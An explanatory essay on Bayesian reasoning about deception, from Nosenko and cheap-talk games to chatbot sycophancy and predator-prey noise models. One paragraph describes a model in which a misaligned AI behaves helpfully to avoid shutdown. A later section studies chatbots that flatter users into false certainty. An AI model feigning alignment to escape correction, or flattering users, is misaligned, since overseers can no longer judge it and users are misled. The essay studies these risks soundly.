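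The step-by-step observer reached the same 81% by mistake, so the conclusion alone doesn't show whether someone's distrust is reasonable. The other observer allowed for a plant in advance and gave it a definite probability. If someone then proved that the source was not a plant, this observer's belief in H would drop to about 5%. The same proof would not change the step-by-step observer's belief, because that observer never considered a plant.

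### Simulated observers

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested belief-based trust on simulated observers. Each observer received ten reports from one source, whose true accuracy ranged from always wrong to always right. The observers initially assumed that the source was right about two times in three. Some adjusted their trust after each report, using a step-by-step model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, while others kept it fixed. Those who adjusted their trust were hardly any more accurate than those who didn't.

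Merdes and colleagues repeated the test with a second model, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and got almost the same result. In that model a source is either perfect or random. Olsson's model also allows for a source that is wrong more often than right, but the simulated observers could not recognise one. They began by trusting the source mildly, so they mistook a steady stream of lies for truths and trusted it more. Starting from neutral would not have helped in Olsson's model, because an observer who thinks a source is equally likely to be wrong or right learns nothing from it.

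Observers did better when they knew beforehand how often hypotheses of this kind are true, and Olsson's observers could then identify some of the liars. But when this knowledge made a hypothesis very likely or very unlikely, observers in both models almost ignored the reports.

Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated a network of 50 observers who could talk to one another and whose evidence was right about two-thirds of the time. None of the observers were programmed to be stubborn or to prefer one answer. Those who adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first than those who did not, but later fell behind because in some runs the network split into two lasting camps. Each camp had come to treat the other as reliably wrong, so hearing the other side's view strengthened its own.

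### Explaining counter-evidence away

Observers can also protect a suspicion by treating evidence against it as a sign that the deception is better than they thought. Such a hypothesis is self-sealing, and suspicions of deception are especially likely to become so. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, calls the deception hypothesis "almost immune to disconfirmation", since almost any evidence can be made to fit. Heuer, a former CIA officer, thought the hypothesis was also attractive because it replaces accident and muddle with an orderly plan, confirms what people think of their enemies, and makes an analyst who spots a deception look clever.

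Explaining evidence away isn't always a mistake, however. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, examine belief in conspiracy theories with a formula from the philosopher of science Michael Strevens. It covers a core belief h and a supporting assumption a that together rule out some observation. When the observation turns up anyway, at least one of them must be false. The new probability of h is

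P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

where P(a|h) is the probability of the assumption if the core belief is true.

In the vault, h could be "a thief has taken the diamond" and a could be "the camera is honest". If an honest camera never makes mistakes, a clean frame means h and a can't both be true, and 1 − P(a|h) is the tampering probability t. Suppose a guard is 90% sure of a theft and gives the camera a 60% chance of being honest. After a clean frame, the probability of theft falls to 78% and the probability that the camera is honest falls to 13%, so the frame lowers the guard's trust in the camera much more than the guard's belief in a theft. A guard who began with 30% for theft and 95% for an honest camera would, reasoning just as correctly, fall to 2% on theft and still be 93% sure of the camera.

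Conspiracy belief can arguably be locally rational. Someone who is already confident of a plot and only moderately trusts the press should doubt the press when it reports that there is no plot. Poth and Dolega point out that scientists reason the same way. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune. Strevens calls successes like this "glorious" rescues. People who suspected a conspiracy behind the Watergate break-in were likewise right to discount the Nixon administration's denials.

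He calls the other kind "desperate". Poth and Dolega's example is the belief that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A photograph of Gates being vaccinated counts against this belief, unless he bribed the nurse to inject salt water. But health workers have a long record of giving the injections they say they are giving, and the microchip theory has no record of successful predictions. A person whose starting probabilities reflected these facts would give up the theory and keep trusting the nurse.

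Poth and Dolega therefore argue that such people are irrational in their starting probabilities and in their failure to do better over time, not in how they update. They concede that some glorious rescues must have looked desperate when scientists first tried them. Under their formula, even a successful rescue leaves the core belief a little less probable than before. Self-sealing reasoners break this limit when they grow more confident of a theft on seeing a clean frame, which is a mistake by the conservation rule in the previous section.

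The first guard's belief in a theft dropped from 90% to 78% after the first clean frame, but a second clean frame would leave it at 78%, because a rigged camera would keep showing clean frames. Similarly, once someone has accepted that there is a cover-up, further denials from the same source don't weaken the theory.

New sources do weaken the suspicion. Suppose four people go into the vault and say that the diamond is there. If there was a theft, each of them, like the camera, has an independent 40% chance of being controlled by the thief. A theft would then require the thief to control the camera and all four people, which is unlikely enough to lower the probability of theft to 8%. The guard can avoid this drop only by supposing that a single plot covers everybody, and a plot that large should have started with a much lower probability than a rigged camera.

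The philosopher Brian Keeley made a similar argument without the arithmetic in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999). He accepted that conspirators plant false evidence, so a theorist can't be faulted simply for doubting what officials produce. But he objected that to maintain a theory for long, believers have to distrust more and more people. They start with the officials, then add the journalists who failed to expose them, and then everyone who could have checked the journalists. Eventually they distrust so many people and institutions that they have little reason to believe anything those sources say, including the reports on which the theory was built.

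Keeley's argument gives no threshold for when distrust becomes too wide, and it is weaker where institutions really have lied together. It also doesn't apply to small plots. Nixon's aides, for example, could keep a secret for a while without help from newspapers.

General distrust can also make contradictory stories more believable. A 2012 study by Michael Wood and colleagues found that people who thought US officials were hiding something about Osama bin Laden's death were more likely to agree both that he was already dead when American forces arrived and that he was still alive. Poth and Dolega argue that this need not be incoherent, because suspecting a cover-up can raise the probability of each story without making anyone sure of either.

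### When the observer stops looking

Distrust can also persist because it stops people from collecting the evidence that would correct it. After five denials, the step-by-step observer thinks the source has a 1% chance of being reliable. A sixth denial would lower the observer's belief in H by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so it would be sensible not to pay for it. Under the correct calculation, the same report would lower belief from 49% to 35%.

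Mistaken distrust therefore tends to last longer than mistaken trust. Someone who keeps using a bad source may eventually discover the mistake, but someone who drops a good one no longer sees the reports that could have shown it was reliable.

Mistaken trust can also be hard to correct if the observer wants to believe. Heuer describes how British intelligence in the Second World War tried to discredit one of the German agents it had secretly taken over, to make its other double agents look more genuine. The Germans would not believe that he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

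### The Nosenko affair

In June 1962 Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, approached the CIA in Geneva. He said a woman had stolen 900 Swiss francs of official money from him, and he offered two secrets in return for 2,000 francs. Both secrets proved accurate. The CIA's *The Monster Plot*, the report of an internal reinvestigation that began in 1976, describes what happened next.

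Nosenko's two handlers cabled within days that he had conclusively proved he was genuine. One of them, Tennent Bagley, then flew to Washington with tapes of the meetings. James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, gave him ten or more volumes of interviews with Anatoliy Golitsyn, another KGB defector, to read over a weekend. Golitsyn had come over in December 1961 with a warning that the KGB was running an enormous disinformation programme against the West. By the end of the weekend, Bagley believed that Nosenko was a plant.

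The suspicion was reasonable at first. The KGB had placed spies inside Western governments, and an earlier defector from Polish intelligence had warned that the KGB would respond to a defection by sending false information. Nosenko's story about the money was odd, and much of what he said overlapped with what Golitsyn had already told the CIA.

The CIA then disguised Nosenko's information as an anonymous letter and asked Golitsyn for his opinion of it. Bagley told him beforehand that the letter might be the start of a disinformation operation connected with Golitsyn's own defection. Golitsyn agreed that there were serious signs of one. Bagley had got the idea from Golitsyn's interviews, so although Golitsyn's agreement looked like confirmation, the CIA was in effect counting his opinion twice.

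Over the next two years the division responsible for Soviet operations built a case against Nosenko by a method that the CIA report calls "mirror reading". If Nosenko said that the KGB had failed to recruit any Americans at the Moscow embassy in some period, the division inferred that it had succeeded. If another source confirmed something he had said, the division took this as a sign that the KGB wanted the CIA to believe it, and that the other source was probably a plant as well. This was Keeley's widening circle of distrust inside the agency, and the report concludes that for years the division could not properly judge any Soviet defector or agent.

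The officers treated missing evidence the same way. The KGB had caught two of the CIA's best Soviet agents, Pyotr Popov in 1959 and Oleg Penkovsky in 1962, and many in the division thought a traitor inside the CIA must have given them away. Nosenko said the KGB had found Popov by following American diplomats. Because he offered no evidence of a traitor, the officers inferred that he was protecting one.

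Golitsyn's first account of the Popov case, in 1962, largely agreed with Nosenko's. In 1964, after reading the CIA's files on the case, he told a completely different story that pointed to an earlier betrayal. The division dropped the first version and used the second to condemn Nosenko.

Nosenko had already defected, on 4 February 1964. A week earlier, the head of the Soviet division had written that the goal must be to "break" him. Officers told him they believed him and promised him a future in America while they discussed how to imprison him. The CIA held him without trial from spring 1964 until October 1967, part of that time in a specially built cell. When the CIA released the 1976 report in 2022, it left out most of the pages about his detention.

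Some of the evidence against Nosenko came from the interrogators' own mistakes. He had described himself as the deputy chief of a KGB section. The division drew up a list of what a deputy chief would do, and he failed to match it. In 1968 someone looked into the Russian word he had used, *zamestitel*, and found that it was often closer to "assistant". A Soviet office might have half a dozen of them.

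Doubters inside the agency ran into the same reasoning. A psychologist who interviewed Nosenko at length in May 1965 later said he had played down his doubts about the theory because the division head had told him that such doubts might make him a suspect too. At the end of that year, an officer in the division wrote a 31-page dissent arguing that Nosenko had done more damage to Soviet intelligence than all other KGB defectors combined. A colleague found the dissent useful but added that "needless to say, the conclusions are false".

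In April 1966 the dissent's author wrote to Richard Helms, then the agency's second-in-command. Helms became its head that June and asked his own deputy to look at the case afresh. The deputy found people's feet "mired in concrete", and nobody could tell him what Nosenko's mission was supposed to be. In October 1967 the CIA's Office of Security took over, moved Nosenko to a comfortable house and began questioning him normally. He readily admitted some lies, including his claim that a telegram had recalled him to Moscow, which he had made to hurry his defection. In 1968 the office concluded that he was who he said he was and that the KGB had not sent him. The FBI reached a similar view.

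Angleton's staff still objected in January 1969, arguing that accepting Nosenko would mean repudiating Golitsyn, whom they considered the only proven source on the KGB for those years. They were rejecting Nosenko because they trusted Golitsyn, even though Nosenko's record was itself evidence about how far to trust Golitsyn.

The 1976 reinvestigation found that Nosenko had been genuine from the beginning and that nothing had emerged since 1962 to support the charges against him, though it added that nobody can ever be certain of a defector. Its tone was plainly impatient with the people it criticised, and "Monster Plot" was the opponents' name for a theory that others called the "master plot". But the mistranslation, Golitsyn's change of story and the treatment of the doubters don't depend on the reinvestigators' opinions. They show that the case against Nosenko was badly made, which is easier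 to establish than his innocence.

### Five ways to judge a suspected deception

Heuer came back to the affair in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), an article for the CIA's in-house journal. He had once believed in the plot but had come to think that Nosenko was genuine. He thought the two sides disagreed partly because they were applying different tests, and he distinguished five. The examples in the table come from the 1976 report.

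| Test | Question | Evidence in Nosenko's case |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Would the adversary have a reason to deceive? | The KGB might have wanted to discredit Golitsyn or protect a traitor in the CIA |
| Anomalies and inconsistencies | Does the source's story hold together? | The stolen francs, the false telegram, the duties of a "deputy chief" |
| Litmus test | Does the source agree with one whose reliability is known? | Golitsyn's account of the KGB and of the Popov case |
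| Cost accounting | Has the source given away more than an adversary would sacrifice? | Hidden microphones in the Moscow embassy, and leads to people working for the KGB |
| Predictive test | Does later evidence turn out as each hypothesis predicts? | No later support for the charges by 1976 |

Bagley and Angleton relied mainly on the first three. Motive is a weak test by itself because a motive is easy to think of. In one conversation in 1962, Bagley and Golitsyn came up with four possible motives: discrediting Golitsyn, kidnapping him, laying false trails and protecting Soviet agents. The deputy who reviewed the case for Helms also asked about motive, but he wanted a specific mission, and when nobody could name one, he counted that in Nosenko's favour.

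The litmus test depends entirely on the reliability of the source used as the standard. The CIA accepted Golitsyn in March 1962, partly because it had little information of its own to check him against. Once his word became the standard, any disagreement between the two men counted against Nosenko, and the officers had no reason to ask which of them was wrong.

Nosenko's defenders pointed to the damage he had done to the Soviet Union. Golitsyn had told the CIA in general terms that there were microphones in the Moscow embassy, but the State Department did nothing until Nosenko supplied details. Searchers then found 52 microphones, 42 of them active, covering most of the offices that mattered to the KGB. It is hard to see why the KGB would have given these up to support a false defector. The suspicious officers could explain such losses as part of a deception, because the Polish defector had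 said that the KGB might sacrifice even its own agents to make a plant credible. When Nosenko gave the lead that identified one Soviet source, they concluded that Golitsyn's information had already put that person at risk.

That answer is legitimate, but it weakens as the KGB's losses grow. If the KGB will give up anything to establish a plant, no amount of good information can clear a genuine defector, and the size of its losses no longer helps to tell the two apart. The predictive test is harder to evade because each side has to commit itself before the evidence arrives. But it takes years, and Nosenko was in a cell during that time.

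Anomalies in a defector's story are evidence of deception only if plants produce more of them than genuine defectors do. Nosenko's interrogators had no such comparison, and their long hostile questioning was likely to produce contradictions in anyone's story. Being more cautious in general would not have helped them. Heuer warned in 1981 that an analyst who becomes more alert to deception will usually discard whatever doesn't fit existing beliefs, even though it may be true. He cited a study of strategic surprise by the historian Barton Whaley, who found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of plans that were fake and rejected four of the five real sets as fakes.

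In *Spy Wars* (2007), written after he had talked to retired KGB officers, Bagley still maintained that Nosenko was a plant sent to hide Soviet penetration of American intelligence. He relied heavily on gaps and contradictions in Nosenko's story, some of which the CIA's explanations don't resolve. But these support his conclusion only if they are more common in the stories of false defectors than in those of real ones. The 1976 report had also found no known case of the KGB sending one of its own officers to discredit an earlier defector.

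## Informants who choose what the observer sees

Unlike a camera, whose error rate doesn't depend on what a guard believes, an informant with something to gain chooses what to report by predicting how the listener will act on it. A listener who knows this will interpret the reports differently, which changes what is worth reporting. Game theorists handle this circularity by treating both people as players and looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

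### What an interested informant can communicate

Suppose an informant knows how serious the threat to the vault is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the guard thinks every level equally likely. The guard wants to match security to the threat. The informant earns more when the bank is nervous, so he wants the guard to act as if the threat were 10 points higher than it is. Reports cost nothing to make and the guard can't check them, a situation economists call cheap talk.

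Suppose an informant wants a guard's estimate of some number to be 10 too high. If the guard took the informant's report at face value, the informant would add 10 to the true number. A guard who expected that would subtract 10, so the informant would add 20, and no exact report would be stable. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the informant can still communicate something, but only by reporting which interval the number lies in.

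With a bias of 10 points, the guard and the informant can do no better than two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". The guard responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, 15 or 65. An informant who knows that the threat is exactly 30 wants the guard to act on 40, which is 25 points from either response, so the informant has no preference between the messages. Below 30 the informant prefers the first message, and above 30 the second, so the informant has no reason to lie. A bias of 5 points allows up to three messages and a bias of 1 point up to seven, while at 25 points or more the guard can learn nothing from the informant.

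Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), a set of lecture slides, adds that talk is useless if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A thief always wants the guard to think the diamond is safe, so the guard learns nothing from a known thief's assurance that it is. An employer has the same problem when asking applicants whether they would be good at the job.

According to the slides, these games also always have a "babbling" equilibrium. If the guard ignores everything the informant says, the informant has no reason to choose words carefully, so the guard is right to ignore them. Distrust can therefore sustain itself between two people who reason correctly and have similar interests. In examples like this one, both would do better on average with more messages.

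### Persuading someone who knows the method

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a sender who can't lie about the evidence but can choose which evidence to look for. In one example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as probable as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full results, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

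Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three innocent ones in seven. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | Convict all 60 |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | Acquit all 40 |

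The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty. She updates correctly in every case. An incriminating result raises her probability of guilt to 50%, and a clearing result lowers it to zero. The average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%, which equals the 30% she started with, as the conservation rule requires. The rule fixes this average but not how her later beliefs spread around it.

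The prosecutor gains because a verdict is all or nothing. When a result that clears a defendant lowers the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to zero, he loses nothing, since she would have acquitted anyway. That lets him raise her belief in the other cases to exactly the level at which she convicts. The judge gains nothing from the evidence, because she is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. She now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones.

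The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is the prior probability of guilt divided by the judge's threshold for convicting, here 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If the judge could commit in advance to convicting only when at least 99% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get a conviction rate of no more than 30.3%, and his best investigation would be almost perfectly accurate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't change the result once he has it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In its example, a central bank publishes a report on the economy. With some probability the government dictates its contents, and firms deciding how much to invest can't tell whether this happened. That probability resembles the guard's t.

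Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor has a 20% chance of being able to replace the result with an incriminating one. The prosecutor can compensate by choosing a more accurate investigation that incriminates only two in seven innocent defendants. The replaced results bring the total back to three in seven, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. But if the prosecutor's chance of replacing the result exceeds three in seven, about 43%, no report can persuade her and she acquits everyone. An adversary who can sometimes tamper with a sensor may therefore want it to be fairly accurate the rest of the time.

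### True reports that build trust

In the prosecutor's case, the judge knows what the prosecutor wants. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who is unsure of the source's motives. A source can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it benefits from supplying accurate and valuable information for a while. At some point, it may benefit from using the reputation this builds to mislead the listener.

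A two-period example shows how much a guard should trust a source after a true report. The source is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy. The source gives the guard two tips, and the guard acts on each or ignores it. If the guard acts on a true tip, the guard gains the amount at stake and an enemy loses the same amount. Acting on a false tip does the reverse, and ignoring a tip changes nothing. Before the second tip arrives, the guard finds out whether the first was true.

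Let p be the guard's initial probability that the source is a friend, and q the chance that an enemy would make the first tip true. After a true tip, Bayes' theorem gives

trust = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The guard can't observe q, but can work it out from the enemy's interests. Let the first tip have a stake of 1 and the second a stake of S. An enemy who lies at once gains 1, and the guard never listens again. An enemy who tells the truth first loses 1 and then gains S by lying, provided the guard acts on the second tip. So an enemy will tell the truth first only if S − 1 > 1, which means the second stake must be more than twice the first.

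Suppose the guard is 80% sure that the source is a friend. If S is 1.5, an enemy would lie on the first tip, so q is 0 and a true first tip proves that the source is a friend. If S is 10, an enemy would tell the truth on the first tip, so q is 1 and a true first tip leaves the guard's trust at 80%. The guard should still act on the second tip, since 80% is better than even. But a guard who took the first tip as proof of friendship would be overconfident about the second, when an enemy would lie.

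A more suspicious guard thinks there is a one in three chance that the informant is a friend. Let S again be 10. If an enemy always told the truth first, a true first tip would leave the guard's trust at a third, and the guard would ignore the second tip. If an enemy never told the truth first, a true first tip would prove that the informant was a friend, so an enemy would do better to send one. In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth first half the time. A true first tip then raises the guard's trust from a third to a half, and the guard acts on the second tip one time in five.

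A trial run on something small is therefore a poor test of a source who knows something bigger is coming. The same reasoning applies to the argument that Nosenko had given away too much to be a plant. The value of his information counts against the plant theory only if no later deception could have justified the KGB in giving it up.

Britain used true reports this way in the Second World War, passing them through double agents to the Abwehr, German military intelligence. The best-known agent, Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, claimed to run a network of informants, all of them invented. In June 1944 his controllers let him send a warning of the Normandy landings, timed to arrive too late to be useful. A few days later he reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. British codebreakers were reading German messages, so the controllers could check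 what the Germans believed.

A listener's reaction can also give information to the source. The blog Vukutu describes how Jebsen, an Abwehr officer discussing defection with the British, told them about all the German agents in Britain, although they tried to stop him. He could then work out which agents the British controlled by seeing which ones they left free. A side with a secret source faces the same danger. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who leaves good information unused for a while, so that the target thinks the spy is uninformed and acts more openly.

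Such deceptions may not last. In Galiani and Mettola La Giglia's *Le Bureau des Légendes* (2026), a theory of double agents, running a mole gradually reveals what kind of mole he is, and the arrangement eventually collapses. It collapses much sooner when more agencies are involved.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes an AI system that is equally likely to share its overseer's aims or oppose them. The system gains 1 point for acting on its own aims and loses 1 for acting against them, but it gains 10 if the overseer leaves it running and loses 10 if the overseer shuts it down. In the equilibrium the paper describes, both kinds of system help people, so helpful behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the overseer can't use it to tell which kind of system it is.

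### Chatbots that flatter

A source can also produce false confidence without any plan to deceive. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user seems to think. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how this tendency might lead people into delusions. It cites a count of almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish ideas, as well as reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

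The model concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A flattering reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, true or not.
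4. The user updates by Bayes' theorem, and the next round begins.

Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5. The user starts out 50% sure of the falsehood and at first takes every reply to be impartial, so each reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 either way. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of flattery from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten points. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes twelve more replies for the falsehood than against it.

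With an impartial chatbot, this happens by bad luck in fewer than 1% of conversations. Flattery raises the rate significantly, even when only one reply in ten is flattering. When every reply is flattering, the rate is one half, because the replies contain no information about the world and the user is equally likely to end up at either extreme. The user is 60% sure after one agreeable reply and 69% sure after two in the same direction. Each increase makes the user more likely to state the same opinion again.

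To separate the effect of flattery from that of unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up replies at random. It led some users to delusion too, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot did at every rate above zero.

They then tried two remedies. The first limited the chatbot to reporting true facts, though it could still choose which of the two to mention. Spirals became less common but still increased with the rate of flattery, and even at a 10% rate they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

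Flattering replies can mislead a user even when the facts in them are true. If the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time, and a flattering chatbot will report that one. An impartial reply would support the falsehood only 40% of the time. Once more than about 42% of replies are flattering, a user who keeps stating the falsehood will hear more for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' replies are flattering. With ten facts to choose from, a chatbot could find one that supported the falsehood in 99% of cases, much as Yudkowsky's clever arguer has plenty of features to mention.

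*Lying and deception in games (2021)* defines deception as saying something that the speaker expects will leave the audience with worse beliefs, so a person can deceive without lying. The simulated chatbot doesn't meet even this definition, because it doesn't need to know the truth and has no preference about what the user ends up believing.

The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might flatter. The user knew how a flattering reply worked but not how often the chatbot gave one, so they revised their beliefs about both the question and the flattery rate. Spirals became much rarer. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at flattery rates from 10% to 50%, but less so from 60% upwards, because users could then tell that the replies followed their own opinions. These users learned little about vaccines, and their belief stayed near 50%.

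Combining the two remedies didn't remove the effect either. Spirals were rarer than for an unwarned user, but they increased with flattery and were significantly more common than the impartial rate when flattery was 20% or higher. For a warned user, the truthful flatterer was more effective than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

However, the danger that remains for a warned user is easy to overstate. The rule that limited the prosecutor also applies here. Someone who starts at 50% with a correct model of the source can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about once in 99 conversations. The warned user starts by treating every rate of flattery as equally likely, so this limit applies to the average over all rates. False certainty can be more common than that at some rates only if it is less common at others. Chandra and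 colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small, but cite a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

The unwarned user is an "ideal Bayesian" only in a narrow sense, because this user is certain that the chatbot is impartial. That is the same mistake as setting t to zero for a camera that a thief may have reached. The large effects come from this assumption, and the warned user's results show how much it matters.

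The model also assumes that the user gets every fact from the chatbot, never stops talking to it, and knows exactly how much each fact should count. Chandra and colleagues treat this ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a spiral, but a real person who asks a friend or reads a newspaper could do better. They acknowledge that the model covers only beliefs, not the long hours and withdrawal from other people that often go with these cases. The simulations show that flattery can cause spirals, but not how many of the real cases it caused.

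### Preventing spirals without preventing learning

In *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) extended these simulations with a proposed remedy called Belief Versioning. It is modelled on the software programmers use to save and restore earlier versions of their work. A monitor tracks the user's beliefs and saves a copy when they are moderate and fairly stable. If confidence rises too quickly, the monitor pushes the belief part of the way back towards 50%. If the user repeatedly resists the push, they are probably looking for validation, and the monitor restores the last saved belief.

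They ran 1,000 conversations of 50 turns for each method, with 90% of replies flattering, and counted a spiral when the user became more than 90% sure of the falsehood:

| Method | Spirals | Average final belief in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.6% | 0.54 |
| Push towards 50% when confidence rises quickly | 16.6% | 0.40 |
| Belief Versioning | 9.0% | 0.32 |
| Continuous push, scaled to predicted risk | 0% | 0.50 |

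The last method produces the fewest spirals, but only because it keeps every user's confidence near 50%, so nobody learns anything. Beaumaster and Schrater rightly call this a trivial solution. A guard could likewise avoid false confidence by ignoring the camera.

Their test for it is weaker than the warning. They reject any method whose average final belief lies between 0.45 and 0.55, but an average near 0.5 can also occur when half the users are sure of the truth and half are sure of the falsehood. The conversations without intervention averaged 0.54, so they should have failed the test, but the paper lists them as passing. Measuring how often users end up believing the truth would be better.

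The evidence for Belief Versioning is also weak. Beaumaster and Schrater kept the simulated user but replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and instructed it to flatter. Spirals fell from 100% to 47% with the simple push and to 16.5% with Belief Versioning. But about two in five of GPT-4o's replies were ambiguous, and they had counted these as support for the user's belief. When they counted them as evidence against it, the spiral rate was zero with the simple push and 37% with Belief Versioning. Without instructions to flatter, GPT-4o caused almost no spirals.

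A more basic difficulty is that the monitor reads and rewrites the simulated user's beliefs directly, which nobody can do to a person. It also interrupts growing confidence whether or not the belief is true, so it could stop someone from correctly concluding that a neighbour was spying on them.

### Hiding in natural noise

All these informants send messages, but a thief may prefer to send none and to move only when something else would explain the sound. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models this as a game between a predator and its prey. In each period the forest makes a noise with some fixed probability. If a predator is present, it can take a step, which improves its chance of a capture but also makes a noise. The prey can't hear the step if the forest is already making a noise. The prey has to decide whether to stay vigilant, which is safe but carries a payoff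 penalty.

If the prey thinks a predator unlikely, the predator can choose to move only when natural noise covers its sounds. The forest then sounds exactly as it would without a predator, so the prey learns nothing by listening longer. Noor and Payró call this a Moriarty strategy, after Sherlock Holmes's enemy. The attackers at Natanz seem to have had a similar idea when they hid their damage among the plant's ordinary breakdowns.

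If the prey is already suspicious, sounding exactly like an empty forest would leave it suspicious, so the predator needs to lower its suspicion. In one type of equilibrium, the predator does this by being noisy at first. Suppose the prey puts the chance of a predator at 50% and will relax at 20%, and the forest makes a noise half the time. The predator also takes an audible step in three out of four periods when the forest is silent. The prey therefore expects a noise 87.5% of the time if a predator is there and 50% of the time if not, so silence is good evidence of safety, and the first silence lowers its estimate from 50% to 20%. From then on, the predator moves only when the forest makes a noise, and the prey's estimate stays at 20%.

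Like the judge, the prey updates its beliefs correctly throughout. The predator risks a run of noises, each of which makes the prey more suspicious. The predator then has to step more often to make the next silence reassuring enough, so the chance of another noise rises from 87.5% to 92.9% after one noise and 96.2% after two. A streak of noises that becomes more likely to continue as it lengthens is therefore a sign of deception.

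A guard could look for such streaks, but finding none would not show that the vault is safe, since a predator facing unsuspecting prey leaves no trace. The result about lengthening streaks of noise depends on an equilibrium in which the predator is infinitely patient and calms the prey as quickly as possible. In another type of equilibrium, where the prey becomes wary after enough noise, the pattern appears in runs of silence instead.

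Noor and Payró compare the predator to a company buying up a rival's shares under cover of normal trading. The luxury group LVMH bought shares in Hermès in blocks of 4.9% because French law required buyers to disclose holdings above 5%. The takeover failed when Hermès noticed how little of its stock was still being traded.

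## Undetectable deception and the threat of paralysis

Suppose a guard watches a diamond through a camera, and any thief who takes the diamond is certain to rig the camera to copy an honest one exactly, including its one wrong frame in a hundred. A frame showing the diamond then has probability 0.99 whether the diamond is safe or stolen, and a frame showing an empty pedestal has probability 0.01 either way. Both likelihood ratios are 1, so a guard who began by estimating a 5% chance of theft will still estimate 5% after a year of watching.

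This is the 1/t limit with t at 100%. More generally, let D be a deception and R the honest world, and suppose that

P(E | D) = P(E | R)

for every sequence of observations E that could turn up. Every likelihood ratio between the two is then 1. If D and R are the only possibilities, the posterior equals the prior whatever the observer sees.

To meet this condition, a deceiver must produce each observation exactly as often as the honest world would. Having the power to produce everything the honest world would produce is not enough, because a deceiver who might just as easily have shown something else does not match those frequencies.

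Philosophers have long imagined such deceptions. The Rebus Community textbook chapter *Skepticism* mentions the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who dreamed that he was a butterfly and wondered on waking whether he was a butterfly dreaming that it was Zhuangzi. In 1641 René Descartes imagined a demon with godlike powers that deceives a person about everything they believe. The modern version is a brain in a vat that scientists stimulate with a computer to give it the experience of an ordinary life.

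If one of these deceptions meets the condition, no observation can refute it. Kicking a stone doesn't rule out the demon, because the demon would have produced the same experience. But this doesn't make the deception probable. Someone who gave the demon one chance in a billion before kicking the stone should give it the same chance afterward.

Observation can't favour a perfect deception over the honest world either, so a guard who grows more suspicious of one while watching the screen is making the self-sealing mistake. The guard should consider the deception only as probable as it was to begin with.

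### A theory that fits any experience

A sceptic may say this is already enough, because nobody has a reason to reject the demon. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, sets out this argument using the brain in a vat. To be justified in believing in the ordinary world, a person needs grounds for rejecting the possibility that they are a brain in a vat. Experience can't provide those grounds, since a brain in a vat would have the same experiences, and reasoning without experience doesn't seem to provide them either. The sceptic concludes that the belief in the ordinary world is unjustified.

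Huemer replies that one of the last two claims must be false, and which one depends on how much the hypothesis includes. The broad form of the hypothesis is only that scientists are stimulating a brain, which is compatible with any experience and so predicts none in particular. To illustrate this, he had a computer make 200 pictures, each with a million randomly coloured pixels, and they all looked like static. If a brain in a vat were equally likely to have any possible sequence of experiences, it would almost certainly experience something like static too.

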